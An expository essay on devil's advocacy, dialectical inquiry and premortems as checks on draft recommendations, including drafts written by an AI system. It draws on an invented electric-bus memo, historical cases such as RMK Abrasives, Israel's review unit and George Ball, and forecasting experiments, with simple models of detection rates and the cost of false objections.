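# Devil's Advocacy, Dialectical Inquiry and Premortems as Checks on Draft Recommendations

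## The three procedures and what it means to find a flaw

Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and the premortem are procedures for attacking a proposal before anyone approves it. Managers use them mostly on plans that would be expensive to undo. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry since 1969.

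Suppose an approver, such as the head of a city department, has an hour to review a draft recommendation (a written proposal for action, with its reasons) from an AI system. The draft is twelve pages long, reads well and contains about forty figures. She has time to check a few of the figures but doesn't know which ones most need checking. She could appoint a challenger, meaning a person, a group or another AI system assigned to attack the draft. Whether this helps depends on what the challenger does and on what counts as help.

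### How the procedures run

In devil's advocacy, a challenger criticizes a recommendation and its assumptions without having to propose an alternative. Tung and Quaddus (2001), in *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches*, ran it with groups of students in a computer-equipped meeting room. Half of each group, the devil's advocates, left while the other half wrote down a set of assumptions and recommendations. The advocates then came back and read and criticized all of it. The writers revised until the advocates had no more complaints or time ran out, and then the whole group voted.

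Those students approved their own plan. When someone else is the approver, the procedure looks more like the one in *Dialectical Approach*, an outline of such methods. An administrator argues for a plan, and an appointed critic searches it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies. The decision makers either read the critic's report or watch the two confront each other, then accept the plan, modify it or have it redeveloped. *A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro, 1984) used another arrangement, in which planners presented their plan at a briefing and the management criticized it, so the challengers and approvers were more or less the same people.

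Dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason brought into corporate planning in 1969, needs a second plan. Cosier (1981), in *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning*, saw this as the fundamental difference from devil's advocacy. In Tung and Quaddus's version, two subgroups start from directly opposite assumptions and develop their own recommendations. They then debate, questioning the validity of each other's work, and the whole group votes on the combined set. An approver outside the debate listens to both sides before deciding, and may well combine parts of both plans into a third. According to Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, the two sides are supposed to argue from identical data, and in Mason's original version nobody introduced new evidence during the debate. The debate was meant to expose the assumptions that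 let people interpret the same data in opposite ways.

Researchers have also used both names for simpler exercises that involve no debate. In several of the experiments that Simko reviews, "dialectical inquiry" meant giving a person a written plan and a written counterplan, and "devil's advocacy" meant giving them a plan with a written critique. Fjermestad found that whether people take an active or a passive part affects the results, so a finding about either procedure needs a note of which version the researchers used.

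In a premortem, a leader tells people that a plan has already failed and has them write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method, and *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps. The team first hears the plan. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and for a few minutes everyone writes alone, listing every possible reason, including those they would ordinarily be afraid to bring up. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason that nobody has yet given, until the list is complete. After the session, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

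Klein calls the underlying technique prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Patty McDermott, who promotes the exercise at the American research organization MITRE, allows two minutes for writing and another two for people to note what they could do to prevent the fiasco. She also describes a workshop in 2022 at which Klein showed the audience an agenda and asked for comments, but nobody had any. When he then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands quickly went up, including hers. Her anecdote illustrates the rationale for a premortem, which is meant to bring out doubts that people already have.

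Researchers have mostly compared these procedures with two other conditions. In the consensus approach, a group discusses freely and seeks agreement, with no assigned opposition; Tung and Quaddus had their consensus groups repeat the discussion and vote until they were unanimous. In the expert approach, decision makers receive one expert report and no critique. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry Effects on Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Group Decision Making*, write that past research had shown both conflict procedures to improve on the expert approach. This is a fairly weak test, since people in the expert condition have less material to work with. The busy department head needs a comparison with spending the same hour checking figures herself, which neither condition quite provides.

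### The bus memo

An invented example shows how differently these procedures can treat the same draft. The transport department of a city with cold winters has an AI system write a memo on replacing its diesel buses. The system recommends buying 60 electric buses from a single supplier, which offers a discount for the large order. The buses have a range of 300 kilometers per charge, and the longest daily route is 240. The range figure is accurate for summer, the only season in which the supplier measured it, as the dates in an appendix show. In January, with a cold battery and the heating on, the same bus can travel only 200 kilometers, so on the longest routes it will run out of charge before the end of the shift.

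Under the expert approach, the department head reads the memo and decides. Nothing draws her to the appendix in particular. If she has run buses through a winter, she may think to ask about it. Otherwise, she will probably approve the memo.

Under the consensus approach, she brings together people from operations, finance and procurement, who talk until they agree. They will ask whether the budget covers the chargers and whether the discount justifies a single order. Someone from operations may well wonder about the cold, but whether he mentions it depends on how close the others seem to agreement and how much he minds delaying them.

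A devil's advocate works through the memo's claims and asks what happens if the supplier goes bankrupt, who else made an offer, and where the figure of 300 kilometers comes from. The last question leads to the flaw if somebody checks the appendix. But the reliance on a single supplier is a weakness everyone can see from the first line. A competent critic can write two pages about it, the department can answer with a penalty clause in the contract, and both can feel they have done their job properly, even though the buses will still stop in January.

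In dialectical inquiry, a second team builds a plan on opposite assumptions. If the memo is based on one supplier being cheaper, the counterplan might split the order between two, and if it is based on electric buses being a mature technology, the counterplan might be to buy hybrids and wait. The debate pushes people to ask what would have to be true for the other plan to be better, and one possible answer is that the electric buses can't cover the routes. But a team can reverse only the assumptions it has noticed, and nobody wrote down that the memo's plan assumes summer conditions all year. Since both sides argue from the same data, the rival plan may use the same 300-kilometer figure. Both plans would then contain the flaw, and the debate would be about price and risk.

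For a premortem, the leader announces that two years have passed and the city has parked the whole fleet. This framing happens to suit the flaw, because anyone who imagines two years of service has to imagine two winters, and a depot supervisor might write "ran flat in the cold" within the first minute. Klein reports a similar case, in which a team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said during the premortem that an algorithm would not fit easily on the laptops used in the field and would take hours to run. He apparently knew this already and needed an occasion to say it. If the transport department invites nobody from the depots, there may be nobody present who knows about the cold, and the list will fill up with strikes, late chargers and budget cuts. Even if the cold does make the list, it will be one of perhaps twenty-five items, and the project manager who reviews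 them later may not look up the test dates.

It seems better not to count the flaw as found if someone in the premortem wrote only "cold weather". A challenge finds a flaw when somebody states it precisely enough for the approver to know what to check. Here, that means stating that the range comes from summer tests and that the winter range may be shorter than the longest routes. The detection rate is the share of flawed drafts in which the challenge finds the real flaw. A false objection is a criticism that sounds plausible but is wrong or does not matter to the decision. If the supplier's finances are sound and other firms could service the buses, the two pages on bankruptcy are a false objection, even if they are well written. An approver who can't check everything could easily mistake them for a valid objection.

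### Five outcomes that come apart

A study of these procedures can measure how many objections people raise, whether they name the real flaw, how far the approver's confidence moves, whether anyone corrects the draft, and how good the final decision is. A gain on any one of these measures does not guarantee a gain on the next.

The number of objections is the easiest measure to count and to inflate. McDermott recommends accepting only new and different reasons during a premortem, which keeps the session moving but also lengthens the list, however good the plan is. Telling an AI system to produce twenty criticisms has the same effect. A review that raises nine objections to the bus memo but doesn't mention winter has still missed the flaw.

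Much the same is true of the amount of disagreement. Tung and Quaddus gave questionnaires to 172 students in 37 groups, and those in the devil's advocacy groups reported more conflict over the issues than those in the dialectical or consensus groups. Tung and Quaddus suggest that a one-way critique allows more focused and intense scrutiny of the problem, which may be right. But the students were dividing a budget among projects and planning a strategy for a troubled college, tasks chosen to have no right or wrong answer. Because the material contained no known mistakes, the study cannot provide a detection rate.

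Confidence can fall for bad reasons. Suppose the nine misplaced objections take the department head from nearly certain about the bus memo to doubtful. She is right to doubt it, but only by luck, and she doesn't know what to fix. The same objections to a sound memo would shake her just as much, and there the doubt would do harm. A drop in confidence is useful to the extent that it is larger for flawed drafts than for sound ones, so a researcher has to test both kinds to measure the difference.

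People's impressions of a challenge are an even weaker guide. Simko describes an experiment in which 84 business students made predictions using advice that either conflicted or more or less agreed. They found the conflicting advice more helpful, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. In Fjermestad (2005), *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, members of dialectical groups rated their evaluation as deeper, while members of consensus groups accepted the decision more readily and were more willing to work together again. An organization might care about either result, but neither is evidence that somebody caught an error.

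After someone names a flaw, someone still has to correct it. In Klein's procedure the project manager does this, and may have the most invested in the plan as it stands. A transport department that hears about the summer tests could add a sentence saying that range varies with conditions, and still order the same 60 buses. A flaw can also be corrected by accident. The department might split the order because of the bankruptcy objection, and the other supplier's buses might have larger batteries.

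Organizations ultimately care about the quality of the final decision, which depends on much besides the draft. Chanin and colleagues had 94 business students, in 24 teams, run simulated companies for three simulated years. They assigned six teams to each of four procedures and compared the teams on profit, return on investment and rank in their industry. This is a far more demanding test than counting objections, but a team's rank also depended on its rivals, which often behaved erratically. A team could win with an undetected error in its plan or lose after removing one, so nobody can infer from the profits which flaws people found.

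Differences in how studies measure success may account for some of the disagreement about which procedure is best. Fjermestad concludes that case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favor devil's advocacy. He points to the difference between active and passive participation, and to the absence of real leadership in the experiments. But according to Chanin and colleagues, the early field studies of dialectical methods also measured success by the subjective opinions of participants or researchers. Experimenters who score predictions or profits are measuring something else, so both groups could be right about what they measured.

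### A hundred drafts

A challenger can have a good detection rate and still not improve the drafts overall. In an invented example, an approver receives 100 drafts, of which 20 contain a serious flaw and 80 are sound. A challenger attacks every draft. It names the real flaw in 12 of the flawed drafts, and the approver corrects 8 of those. It also raises a false objection to 24 of the sound drafts, and the approver makes 8 of those worse by accepting the objection.

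| | Flawed drafts (20) | Sound drafts (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's objection | Names the real flaw in 12 (60%) | Raises a false objection in 24 (30%) |
| Approver's response | Corrects 8 (40%) | Makes 8 worse (10%) |
| Bad drafts at the end | 12 | 8 |

Without the challenger, the approver would have signed 20 bad drafts. With it, she still signs 20, of which 12 contain their original flaw and 8 were sound until she changed them. The 60% detection rate is accurate and would look good in a summary, but she spoiled as many drafts as she corrected.

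The approver in this example acts on 8 of the 12 real flaws and 8 of the 24 false objections, so she is twice as likely to act on a real flaw as on a false objection. That isn't enough, because there are twice as many false objections and she ends up acting on equal numbers of each. If she had recognized and dismissed all 24, she would have had 12 bad drafts instead of 20 with the same challenger.

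The 8 corrections and the 8 new errors may not matter equally. If the corrections include the bus memo and the new errors are mostly unnecessary delays, the challenge was well worth having. It could just as easily do more harm than good, if a false objection stops a good project while the corrections only improve small purchases.

The balance also depends on how many drafts were flawed. Write p for the share of drafts that are flawed, c for the share of flawed drafts that the approver corrects, and h for the share of sound drafts that she worsens. The net gain per draft is pc − (1 − p)h, which is zero when p = h/(c + h). With c at 0.4 and h at 0.1, this happens at p = 0.2, which is why she corrects as many drafts as she worsens when 20 in 100 are flawed. If 50 in 100 were flawed, the same challenger and approver would correct 20 drafts and worsen 5. If only 5 in 100 were flawed, they would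 correct 2 and worsen 9 or 10.

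## Case reports from companies and governments

Unlike someone who invents an example such as the bus memo, managers with a real plan do not know where its flaw is, and they may lose money or their jobs if nobody finds it. Dialectical inquiry began in a company under that kind of pressure, and governments have kept official critics to argue about war. Case reports describe what people did with a challenge when the stakes were high, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the challenge improved the decision.

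### RMK Abrasives

Richard Mason introduced dialectical inquiry to corporate planning in 1969, applying an idea of C. West Churchman, a philosopher at Berkeley. Churchman (1966), in *Hegelian Inquiring System*, a working paper partly funded by NASA, started from the puzzle that every good inquiry aims at objectivity although nobody can easily say what objectivity is. Most people look for it in agreement among experts, but experts may agree because they share an unexamined assumption. A planner who follows the philosopher Hegel therefore sets opposed views against each other to expose such assumptions. Ian Mitroff and Murray Turoff explain the reasoning this way in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff (1975), *The Delphi Method*.

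Mason tried the idea at RMK Abrasives. According to Mitroff and Turoff, the company's top executives had split into two groups with nearly opposite views of what the company was and how to manage it. They had to make a decision that the company's survival depended on, and each group had its own plan. No technical study could settle the matter, because both plans rested on many assumptions, a lot of them unstated, and the executives had no time to wait to see which were true.

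Mason got permission to stage a debate and, as Simko describes it, presented both sides himself, emphasizing the assumptions behind each. He showed that every one of the company's ordinary operating figures, such as profit and return on investment, could support either plan. To take an invented example, suppose the margin on an old product has fallen. Executives would see a reason to cut costs if they assumed that customers care mostly about price, but a reason to replace the product if they assumed that customers want something better. RMK's executives had thought they were arguing about the figures. After watching the debate, they had to write a new plan that dealt with the contradictions Mason had exposed.

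In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), Mason wrote that a good planning technique should expose the assumptions under a plan so that management can reconsider them, and should suggest new and more relevant ones. He offered the study at RMK as evidence that his method could reveal assumptions. Both criteria concern the quality of the discussion, so a technique could meet them without improving the company's results.

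So we can't tell whether the debate found a real flaw, because Mason laid out the assumptions under each plan but nobody established which of them were false. Mason also had genuine dissent to work with, meaning opposition from people who hold the opposing view. He gave structure to a dispute between two groups that already disagreed, so the RMK case offers little guidance on how well it would work to assign loyal employees to write a counterplan.

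### Surfacing assumptions

Mitroff, the management researcher James Emshoff and several colleagues then turned Mason's debate into a repeatable method. They thought managers had so much information that they could justify almost any strategy. *Assumptional Analysis* describes the method as a systematic way to uncover a policy's key assumptions, work out their effects and challenge them.

Simko describes the four-step version that Emshoff and Mitroff published in 1978. Participants first work backward from each existing strategy, and the data behind it, to the assumptions it needs. They then negate those assumptions and return to the data to see whether the negations support a different strategy. Third, they pool the old and new strategies and look for a set of assumptions that everyone can accept. Finally, they derive the strategy they consider best from that set. Participants also rate how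 important and how certain each assumption seems, which helps them decide what to argue about.

Working backward partly solves a problem with the bus memo, whose writer never stated that the plan assumes summer conditions. A team that asks what must be true for 60 electric buses to cover the routes will at least write down "the range is 300 kilometers". But the team could still miss the flaw when it rates its assumptions. Most people would rate the range as important but fairly certain, since the supplier measured it, and would discuss next year's electricity prices instead.

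Mason and Mitroff used a similar procedure at a company they disguised as "Majestic Metals". Managers formed groups, identified their assumptions and debated, first within each group and then between groups, before agreeing on a plan. Mason and Mitroff concluded that the managers had decided with the broadest possible knowledge. Mitroff and Emshoff (1979), who also worked through an actual case in *On Strategic Assumption-Making*, wanted each side to see that its assumptions were open to question rather than try to win.

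Other organizations tried related methods. One researcher used dialectical inquiry with a university faculty that was making personnel decisions. *The Application of Behavioral and Philosophical Technologies to Strategic Planning* describes two and a half years of work at the United States Census Bureau, where planners wanted the agency to plan for the future it desired instead of reacting to events. The length of that effort shows at least that a large public agency can tolerate extensive structured planning.

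The same people tended to design the method, run the sessions and report the results. Their clients were also unusual. Mason and Mitroff said that their studies often began when managers had lost faith in traditional planning, and such managers might welcome almost any new procedure. Several days of concentrated attention from top management could also improve a neglected plan, even without a debate.

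### Cosier against Mitroff and Mason

Richard Cosier, a management researcher who preferred controlled experiments, thought the case reports proved very little. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978) acknowledged in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* that the few field studies reported generally positive reactions, but none had demonstrated better performance or more effective plans.

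Cosier also doubted that a counterplan was necessary. He and Charles Schwenk argued that people given two contradictory plans tend to choose between them, whereas people given a plan and a critique have to re-examine the plan's assumptions. Devil's advocacy would then bring most of the benefit with less work, since the critic doesn't have to develop an alternative plan.

In *A critical view of dialectical inquiry as a tool in strategic planning*, Cosier and Aplin (1980) randomly assigned 32 professional planners from the charity United Way of America to dialectical inquiry or one of three other conditions. Each planner wrote a planning report on the same case. Judges generally rated the reports from the dialectical condition as inferior and, according to Simko, found them excessively cautious. But Cosier and Aplin ran the study by mail, so each planner read the material alone and had nobody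 to argue against.

Mitroff and Mason replied that experiments of this kind had not tested their method. They argued that a true dialectic needs at least two groups who see a problem in markedly different ways and help define it. Mitroff described the method as a way for interested parties to learn and invent alternatives through heated debate, rather than to pick the best item from a list. He and Mason also held that planning was largely a metaphysical subject that could not be studied with traditional scientific experiments. Cosier (1981) answered in *Further Thoughts on Dialectical Inquiry* that planning needed controlled experiments and that his opponents were failing to accept unfavorable evidence. Elsewhere, he asked where medicine would be if doctors dismissed all research done outside real settings.

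Cosier was right that the cases were inconclusive. RMK's executives had a deadline and would have had to decide something even without Mason. They might have reached the same plan or a better one, and no description of the debate, however detailed, can rule this out. Cosier's case for devil's advocacy is weaker. If dialectical inquiry does worse than devil's advocacy once researchers remove the debate, they have learned that a written counterplan is a poor aid for a person working alone, but not much about a group of executives who disagree about their company's future.

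So Mitroff and Mason's complaint about the participants is fair. An undergraduate with no stake in a company has no old assumptions about it to give up. But they had little reason to conclude that experiments could not test the method. A researcher could recruit twenty divided management teams, randomly assign ten to hold a structured debate, and have outside judges rate all the resulting plans without knowing which teams had debated. The study would be expensive and slow, but feasible. Mitroff's claim that debate produces new alternatives is also easy to test by counting the alternatives before and after. If Mitroff and Mason may dismiss every unfavorable experiment as too artificial, and no case report includes a comparison, it is hard to see what result could count against the method.

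The two sides were partly talking about different outcomes. Mitroff allowed that experiments might be best for choosing from a reasonably complete set of alternatives, while dialectical inquiry might be best for discovering that set. This difference may help explain the split Fjermestad found between case studies and experiments, but it does not show that either side's preferred method catches errors.

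Mitroff and Turoff considered the method extremely unsuited to clear-cut problems, for which conflict may just waste time. The bus memo's flaw is very clear-cut once someone opens the appendix. But the department head doesn't know beforehand whether her draft contains a wrong number or a debatable view of the future, so she can't easily choose the procedure to suit the flaw.

The case reports are good evidence on the narrower question of whether executives will use the procedure, which the experiments of the time could not test. A procedure that people refuse to use has no value, however well it performs with students. Executives who disagreed about the survival of their company agreed to hear their opponents' assumptions laid out, and then worked on a common plan.

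### Israel's review unit

Unlike Mason's debate, which was a single event, Israel gave the job of disagreeing to a permanent office. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence misread Egyptian President Anwar Sadat's intentions, and the attack on Yom Kippur caught the country unprepared. Al Majalla, an Arab news magazine, reports that military intelligence created this office in 1974 after an investigating committee recommended it. Its Hebrew name means roughly "department of control", but people often call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase for the idea that the opposite turned out to be true. Its staff check other branches' assessments and argue against them.

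Bar (2024), in *7 October*, describes a unit with the same mandate under the name "Other Opinion", so the unit's origin and purpose seem fairly well established. He also recalls a second reform, when the government let the Mossad and the Shin Bet, the foreign and domestic security services, set up their own analytic departments, which could take their estimates directly to political leaders. In Bar's account, this variety of opinion gave way to consensus over the years. The review unit lost officers, its commander's rank fell, and by October 2023 it no longer mattered. Army records could confirm the changes in staffing and rank, but the claim that the unit no longer mattered is Bar's judgment, made after the disaster.

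On October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit said afterward that he had warned of trouble four times in the preceding weeks. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he sent papers on September 21 and 26 to all the senior decision makers in the army and the government. He also made his case in person twice, in a speech at the intelligence branch's yearly assessment on September 26 and the next day at a weekly discussion that the branch's commander attended.

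The evidence for these warnings is only slightly better than rumor. The newspaper was relaying a Channel 12 television report, which quoted a letter the officer wrote on December 3, eight weeks after the attack. By then he had reason to remember his doubts as clearer than they were. But he gave exact dates and said that many people had received the papers, which others could check, so he probably didn't invent these details. The papers themselves would show what he wrote, and the recipients could say whether they read them.

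If the letter is accurate, he challenged the right assumption. Most of the army and government believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet in Gaza. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel was moving toward normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. The quoted passages contain no date, place or method of attack. "A confrontation" could have meant rocket fire, which requires different preparations from a mass assault on border towns. This may be why the peer-reviewed article *Israeli Intelligence Was Caught Off Guard* can state that Israel had no concrete warning without contradicting him.

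More specific warnings came from people whose job was to watch Hamas rather than to disagree with colleagues. Lawfare, an American publication on national security, describes a young noncommissioned officer who warned her commanders in July 2023 that Hamas intended a massacre in the border communities. Over six months she wrote three warnings about exercises in which Hamas rehearsed raids on civilian and military targets. Soldiers who watched the border also reported suspicious activity, and senior officers largely ignored them. IDA, an American defense research institute, quotes an email from late September or early October by "Sergeant V", possibly the same person, who served in the signals intelligence unit 8200. The sergeant insisted that the attack plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied to the warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

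The review unit's challenge was like asking whether the plan in the bus memo was safe, while the junior analysts' warnings were like pointing out the summer test dates. The analysts gave a commander something specific to check, which was whether Hamas was rehearsing raids on particular kinds of targets, but at least one senior officer dismissed the possibility. These reports suggest that several people identified the flaw and their superiors did not act on it. The review unit's role is harder to classify because it identified the mistaken assumption but, judging by the published excerpts, missed the plan of attack.

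The unit's superiors may have had a reason to discount its warnings. A unit that exists to contradict the prevailing assessment will predict trouble whenever that assessment is calm, so its warnings will be wrong until the month an attack comes. Judging the September papers fairly would require knowing how often the unit had raised the same alarm in earlier years. A commander who had seen ten such papers followed by quiet autumns would have learned to skim the next one, but one who had rarely received such warnings would have had much less excuse.

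### Dissenters under Johnson

The psychologist Irving Janis raised the same concern about half listening in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), which examined how Lyndon Johnson and his advisers kept escalating the war in Vietnam although some of them had doubts. Janis drew on a 1968 essay by James Thomson, a former official, that described the "domestication" of dissenters. In Janis's account, a doubter could stay in the group if he kept his objections from outsiders and did not attack the basic assumptions behind decisions already made. Once a dissenter's objections become predictable, the group can hear them and carry on as before. Johnson reportedly greeted one doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."

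Thomson's main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state, whose colleagues encouraged him to serve as the administration's devil's advocate on Vietnam and occasionally asked for his views. Thomson supposed that Ball then felt he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt they had given the case for restraint a full hearing.

Ball did attack the basic assumptions, so he does not fit Janis's description very well. In October 1964 he questioned the whole case for a larger war in a memorandum of more than sixty pages. On July 1, 1965, he warned Johnson that American troops would suffer heavy casualties in a war they were poorly equipped to fight, and urged him to cut the country's losses. Johnson heard these objections and still announced a large increase in troops before the end of the month.

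Ball also rejected the label. He wrote in his memoirs that Johnson had called him the devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard of his opposition would not think the administration was divided. He was annoyed that academics later treated his efforts as a stylized exercise. By his account, his dissent was genuine, but the president described it as assigned. Psychologists have since studied the difference between genuine and assigned dissent in the laboratory.

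The devil's advocate label may have made Ball's warnings easier to dismiss, as Thomson's account suggests. But without it, Johnson, who wanted to appear to lead a united government, might have stopped inviting him to meetings. Janis still recommended assigning a devil's advocate at policy meetings, provided the leader took the role seriously. We can't tell from the 1965 record whether Johnson would have listened to Ball without the label or just heard less from him.

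## Experiments in which people read a written critique

When Johnson set Ball's warnings aside, he was judging a colleague and a political situation as well as an argument. Management researchers such as Richard Cosier and Charles Schwenk removed most of these personal and political influences. In many of their experiments, participants worked alone, read a report with or without a critique attached, and then made a forecast or recommended a strategy. This is fairly close to what a department head does when reading an AI system's draft with a page of objections attached, though it has little in common with a cabinet meeting.

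### Forecasting from three ratios

Much of the early research used a multiple-cue prediction task, in which a person forecasts one number from several others that are imperfectly related to it. Chanin and Shapiro (1982), in *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies*, describe the version that Cosier and his associates used. Participants forecast a company's price-earnings ratio (share price divided by earnings per share) from three cues: the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts), inventory turnover (roughly, how many times a year the company sells its stock) and the ratio of debt to equity.

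In a task of this kind, the researcher first fixes a rule that links the cues to the answer. It usually has the form

y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + e

where y is the price-earnings ratio, a is a constant and the x's are the cues. Each b is a weight that determines how much a cue matters, and e is a random error that prevents anyone from forecasting perfectly. Participants don't see the rule. They read some advice about it, receive the cues for one company after another, and forecast each ratio. The researcher then measures how far each forecast is from the true figure.

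*Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods* (Schwenk and Cosier, 1980) compared three conditions that differed in the advice people read. Everyone read an expert's report that made assumptions about which cues matter. People in the devil's advocacy condition also read a critique of those assumptions, and people in the dialectical inquiry condition also read a counter-report.

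Participants in this task can be wrong, unlike the students in Tung and Quaddus's study, who worked on problems with no right answer. The expert can also be wrong, because the researcher decides whether the report's assumptions match the rule. Cosier's experiments included conditions with both correct and incorrect expert assumptions.

An invented company, for example, turns over its inventory 8 times a year and has $1.50 of debt for every dollar of equity. The expert assumes that investors reward fast sales and forecasts 4 plus twice the turnover, which gives 20. The counter-report is based on the assumption that investors mostly fear debt, so its forecast is 20 minus 8 times the debt-equity ratio, which gives 8. A cautious reader might average the two and forecast 14. The table shows how far off each forecast would be if the true figure were 20, 8 or 14.

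| Forecast | Expert is right (20) | Counter-report is right (8) | Truth is halfway (14) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the expert (20) | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Follow the counter-report (8) | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Split the difference (14) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Splitting the difference does best on average because the researcher made the expert right in only one of the three conditions. If the expert were right nine times in ten and the counter-report once, following the expert would give an average error of 1.2, compared with 6 for splitting the difference. The share of wrong experts in an experiment can therefore make a procedure look better or worse, even if every participant reads carefully.

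The design can also show whether readers can tell a real flaw from a false objection. If the critique attacks the same assumptions in every condition, it identifies a real flaw when the expert is wrong and raises a false objection when the expert is right. Researchers can then compare readers' responses by reporting the two conditions separately. This information is needed for the first section's example of a hundred drafts.

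### Cosier's results

According to Chanin and Shapiro, Cosier's laboratory studies found dialectical inquiry less effective than devil's advocacy and the expert approach, or at best equally effective. Chanin and Shapiro preferred dialectical methods and thought these studies had misinterpreted the idea, so they had no reason to exaggerate the bad results.

Dialectical inquiry's failure to beat the expert approach is more striking than its failure to beat devil's advocacy. People who read a counter-report get everything that people in the expert condition get, plus a second account of how the cues work. If they forecast no better, either the second account didn't help, or it helped when the expert was wrong and hurt about as much when the expert was right. An average over all the conditions can't distinguish these explanations.

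In an experiment published in 1980, Cosier compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in three decision-making contexts, with goals at three levels of difficulty. Performance under the two procedures did not differ significantly over all the contexts, but context appeared to be important for people who received the dialectical treatment. This seems plausible, since a counter-report argues for a particular alternative, which will help a lot when it is close to the truth and mislead people when it isn't. A critique that only casts doubt on the expert leaves readers freer to work out the weights for themselves, so its usefulness may vary less.

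The goals had a significant effect on decision quality only when Cosier divided people by how relevant and meaningful they found the goals. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because an experimenter can't randomly assign people to find a goal meaningful. People who found the goals meaningful may already have been more diligent or better at forecasting.

The order in which people encountered the contexts also mattered. Perhaps someone whose first few forecasts show that the expert is reliable is less sympathetic to the next critique, while someone who starts with a bad expert becomes suspicious. Approvers who read drafts every week would have the same kind of history, which a one-off experiment with fresh participants would miss.

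The 32 United Way planners in Cosier and Aplin's postal experiment wrote reports on a business case instead of making forecasts. Cosier and Aplin report that the judges considered the degree of risk in the devil's advocacy reports significantly more appropriate than that in the dialectical reports. The experiment had four conditions, so each had only about eight planners. A difference between two groups of eight normally has to exceed about one standard deviation, which is a large effect, to be statistically significant. The result on risk may be real, but a study this small would miss most effects of a more ordinary size and tends to exaggerate those it detects.

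### Which document comes first

Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, found signs that the order in which people received the material could affect the results, which could undermine comparisons between the two procedures. Given this and the mixed findings of earlier work, they seriously questioned how researchers had put both procedures into practice.

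Reading order could distort a result. Suppose that people give 60% of their trust to whatever they read last. With the invented company, someone who reads the counter-report last will forecast 12.8, and someone who reads the expert last will forecast 15.2. If the expert is right and the true figure is 20, the first reader is off by 7.2 and the second by 4.8. A researcher who always put the counter-report last would blame dialectical inquiry for an error that partly came from the order. If people gave more trust to whatever they read first, the bias would run in the opposite direction.

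The usual remedy is to give half the participants the materials in reverse order. This is easy with two rival plans but harder with devil's advocacy, since a critique of a report makes little sense to someone who hasn't read the report. Comparing the two procedures fairly may therefore require more than changing the order of the materials.

Schweiger and Finger describe the effects as potential, so their study gives a reason to distrust the earlier comparisons but doesn't reverse their results. It also raises the question of whether an approval screen for AI drafts should show objections above or below the draft. An approver who reads the objections first may doubt every claim in the draft, while one who reads them last may already have made up her mind. The forecasting experiments don't establish which arrangement is better, but an organization could try both on drafts with known flaws.

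### A business case instead of a formula

Forecasting a ratio from three cues leaves out most of what planners do, such as identifying the options. Schwenk's 1984 experiment, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, was closer to their work. Participants read a case about a company, listed alternative strategies and made recommendations. They received the expert, devil's advocacy or dialectical treatment, either in writing or on videotape, except for a control group that had no planning assistance.

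Most studies of the time compared a critique with an expert report. If people who read the critique do better, it may have improved their thinking, or it may only have undone some damage that the report did. The control group, which never saw the report, helps to separate these possibilities.

People who read the critique came up with more strategic alternatives (options for the company as a whole, such as entering a new market) than people who read the expert report alone or the dialectical material. But they came up with fewer alternatives for functional areas, such as marketing or production, than the control group did. Videotaped versions of the expert report and the dialectical treatment also reduced the number of functional alternatives.

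So the critique seems to have changed the kind of ideas people had more than it increased their number. Its readers had an advantage in strategic alternatives over people who had received other written advice, but the main results don't include a similar advantage over people who had received none. Perhaps people who read an expert report are drawn toward its plan, and a critique partly frees them. If AI drafts have the same narrowing effect, an approver might benefit from writing down her own options before opening the draft, which takes less effort than a critique. Schwenk's experiment suggests this but did not test it.

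The main results don't show either effect on alternatives for the videotaped critique. This difference might arise because readers can go back and compare an objection with the sentence it attacks, which is awkward to do with a tape. It could also be due to chance, since an experiment with seven groups and several outcomes allows many comparisons.

The critique reduced the expert report's influence on people's final recommendations, while the dialectical treatment did not. This is the finding most relevant to approvers. It is consistent with Cosier and Schwenk's earlier argument that people given two plans tend to choose between them.

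Whether less influence is an improvement depends on how good the report is. Let w be the weight a reader puts on the expert's forecast, with the remaining weight on an opposing forecast, and let q be the probability that the expert is right. For simplicity, assume that otherwise the opponent is right. If the forecasts are a distance D apart and the penalty for an error is its square, the average penalty is

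D²[q(1 − w)² + (1 − q)w²]

which is smallest when w equals q. Ideally, in other words, a reader's trust in the expert matches how often the expert is right. With forecasts 12 apart and an expert who is right 80% of the time, complete trust gives an average penalty of 28.8. Reducing the weight to 0.8 lowers the penalty to about 23, but reducing it to 0.5 raises it to 36. A critique that makes people slightly more skeptical helps here, and one that persuades them to meet in the middle leaves them worse off than if they had never read it.

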